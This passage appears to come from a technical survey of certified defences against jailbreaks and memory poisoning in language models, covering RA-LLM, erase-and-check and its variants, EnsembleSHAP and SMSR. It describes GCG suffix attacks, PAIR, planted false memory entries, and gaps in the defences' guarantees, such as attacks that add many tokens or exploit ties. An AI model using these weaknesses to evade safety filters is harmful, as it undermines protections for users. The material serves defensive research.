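The GCG prompts were made in advance against the undefended model, while PAIR attacked the defended one. By the stricter measure, self-denoising is best against both. If only harmful answers count as failures, all three defences stop every GCG prompt, and self-denoising has no advantage against PAIR either. The stricter measure matters for ordinary users because a model that can't understand altered harmful requests will probably struggle with altered harmless ones too.

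### RA-LLM: counting refusals

RA-LLM, the defence by Cao and colleagues, uses the copies only to decide whether to answer. The model first responds to the original prompt. If it doesn't refuse, RA-LLM makes 20 copies of the prompt, drops a random 30% of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model's replies begin like a refusal. It rejects the prompt if the model refuses at least five copies (more than 20%). Otherwise the user gets the answer to the original prompt, so the dropped tokens don't affect its quality.

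On Vicuna, RA-LLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98.7% to 10.7%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. On Guanaco, another open model, that share fell from 95.3% to 92.0%. On GPT-3.5, RA-LLM reduced the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 82.0% to 8.0%.

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem about when RA-LLM must reject an attacked prompt. They compare the attacked prompt with a version that has blank tokens in place of the attacker's text. If a copy drops all the added tokens, the model receives the same input from both versions. Let *c* be the share of copies that keep at least one added token. Given enough copies, if the model refuses more than 20% + *c* of the copies of the blank version, wherever the blanks are, it must refuse more than 20% of the copies of the attacked prompt.

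At the published settings, this theorem covers at most one added token, whereas GCG commonly adds about 20. With one added token, *c* is 70%, so the model would have to refuse more than 90% of the copies. With two, *c* is at least 91%, and the required share is above 100%. Covering 20 added tokens would mean dropping more than 92% of the tokens, which would leave about three in a 36-token prompt. The low success rates are measured results that the theorem does not explain.

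RA-LLM saves time by generating only the first ten tokens of each reply and stopping once the model has refused enough copies. Cao and colleagues found that it added less than 20% to the time of a normal answer, but they measured this on attacked prompts, where the program can often stop early. Harmless prompts usually need all 20 copies, so the added time for ordinary users is probably higher.

Two automated attacks that searched directly against RA-LLM never succeeded. Cao and colleagues suspect that the fixed refusal message gave the search no feedback to guide it. TextFooler faces the same obstacle when the vote is one-sided.

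### Erase-and-check: a guarantee without a vote

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use a much simpler proof. Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. If an attacker may add up to *d* tokens to the end of a request, erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the *d* shorter versions made by erasing the last 1 to *d* tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

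If an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request, the version with those tokens erased is the original request. The attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The proof does not need a majority vote, random sampling or any assumption about what the attacker wrote.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small BERT-like classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter. DistilBERT's result comes from 120 test requests, so its accuracy on similar requests is at least 97.5% at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only text added to a request that the filter detects in its original form, and does not apply if the attacker rewords the request.

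A majority vote over the same shortened versions would certify at most *d*/2 added tokens, because more than half of the versions would have to look harmful. Erase-and-check does better because it protects only against harmful prompts being mistaken for safe ones. Kumar and colleagues argue that people have little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. However, every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, erase-and-check still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

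The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. The harmful requests in the tests average about 16 tokens, so 20 added tokens make a prompt of 36:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth with prompt length *n* | Checks for 36 tokens, *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | *nd* | 531 |
| Separately, anywhere | *n*^*d* | about 55 billion |

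The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of scattered tokens grows. With DistilBERT on one A100, checking a safe prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

### Cheaper variants without the certificate

Kumar and colleagues offer three faster variants that give up certified guarantees. They write that in many applications "certified guarantees may not be needed" and that a faster procedure may be preferable.

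- **RandEC** checks the prompt and a random selection of the erased versions.
- **GreedyEC** tries erasing each token in turn, keeps the version that looks most harmful to the filter, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.
- **GradEC** uses the filter's gradients to search for tokens to erase.

The tests used a version of GCG adapted to fool the DistilBERT filter, and the attack added up to 20 tokens to the end of the prompt. Without erasing, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce detection to zero.

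| Method | Checks for a 36-token prompt | Attacked prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, text added at the end | 21 | 100% of test requests, proved |
| RandEC, 30% of erased versions | 7 | over 90%, measured |
| GreedyEC, nine rounds | up to 289 | over 94%, measured |
| GradEC, 100 steps | about 100, plus gradients | 76%, measured |

Of RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, only RandEC needs fewer checks than the certified method in this setting. RandEC took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, GreedyEC up to 0.06 and GradEC up to 0.4. The certified method needs only 14 more runs of a small classifier than RandEC, so there is little reason to give up the certificate here.

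RandEC retains a weak guarantee, although Kumar and colleagues don't claim one. Each erased version has a 30% chance of being in the sample, so RandEC checks the original request at least 30% of the time, whatever the attacker adds within the limit. The measured detection rate is much higher because the filter also flags as harmful many versions that contain a few leftover tokens or lack the last few words of the request. An attacker could try to make those versions look safe too, and the proof would then support only the 30%.

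GreedyEC is more useful when the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere. It then needs the same 289 checks instead of 55 billion, and it doesn't need to know where the added text is. RandEC would still need about 16 billion checks at the same sampling rate. But the published detection rates are for text added at the end, and the attack targeted the filter without taking the greedy search into account. GreedyEC also flagged up to 4% of safe prompts.

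### Explaining a vote

When a defence rejects a prompt or an attack gets through, the defender may want to know which words were responsible. Standard explanation methods run a classifier on perhaps 1,000 altered versions of the text. If each prediction is a vote over 1,000 copies, one explanation takes a million runs of the base model.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses the votes the defence has already collected. To score a word, it takes the copies that show the word, finds the share that voted for the winning label, and divides that share by the number of words in the text. In the earlier five-copy example with "I truly like this movie", all three copies that show "like" are positive, so its score is 1/5. Two of the three copies that show "truly" are positive, so its score is 2/15. The five scores add up to 0.6, the share of positive votes. Once the votes are collected, the calculation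 takes about 0.03 seconds.

Wang and Jia also prove a form of robustness for the explanation. If an attacker flips the label by changing a few words, the proof limits how well the attacker can keep those words out of the list of important ones. It does not protect the label itself, and is mainly useful after an attack has exceeded the certified radius, when the changed words should be among those with the highest scores.

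### SMSR: random samples of an agent's memory

Some language models run as agents that store notes from past sessions and retrieve them to answer later questions. An attacker who plants a false note can influence the answers other users get. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) applies the masking argument to this memory, with stored entries in place of words.

SMSR first attaches a cryptographic signature to every entry written through the normal route and ignores unsigned ones. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database. Signing can't stop a legitimate user from planting a false entry, because SMSR signs that entry too. SMSR therefore retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and answers the question five times, each time using five of them chosen at random. A judge labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common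 label.

With one planted entry, each sample has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five samples include it is 10.4%, which is the limit Sharma proved on malicious majorities. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The limit rises to 40.2% with two planted entries and 68.4% with three, so the guarantee depends on how many entries an attacker can write.

The 10.4% limit comes from using only five samples. In a vote over all 15,504 possible samples, a single planted entry could affect only a quarter of the votes, so it could never affect a majority. With 11 samples, the limit falls to 3.4%.

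The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers can tie with two others, and if ties go to the attacker, the worst-case limit is 36.7%. Requiring three matching labels would fix this. The judge is harder to replace because each test scenario came with a correct answer and the attacker's false one, which a deployed system would not have. If its judge could recognise malicious answers without these reference answers, the system could block them directly, without a vote.

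SMSR makes ten calls to a language model per question instead of one, and the share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. An uncertified defence, which compares the model's answers with and without memory, let through 3.8% of attacks in the same setting. Sharma treats the two results as comparable and argues for SMSR on the basis of its proved limit.
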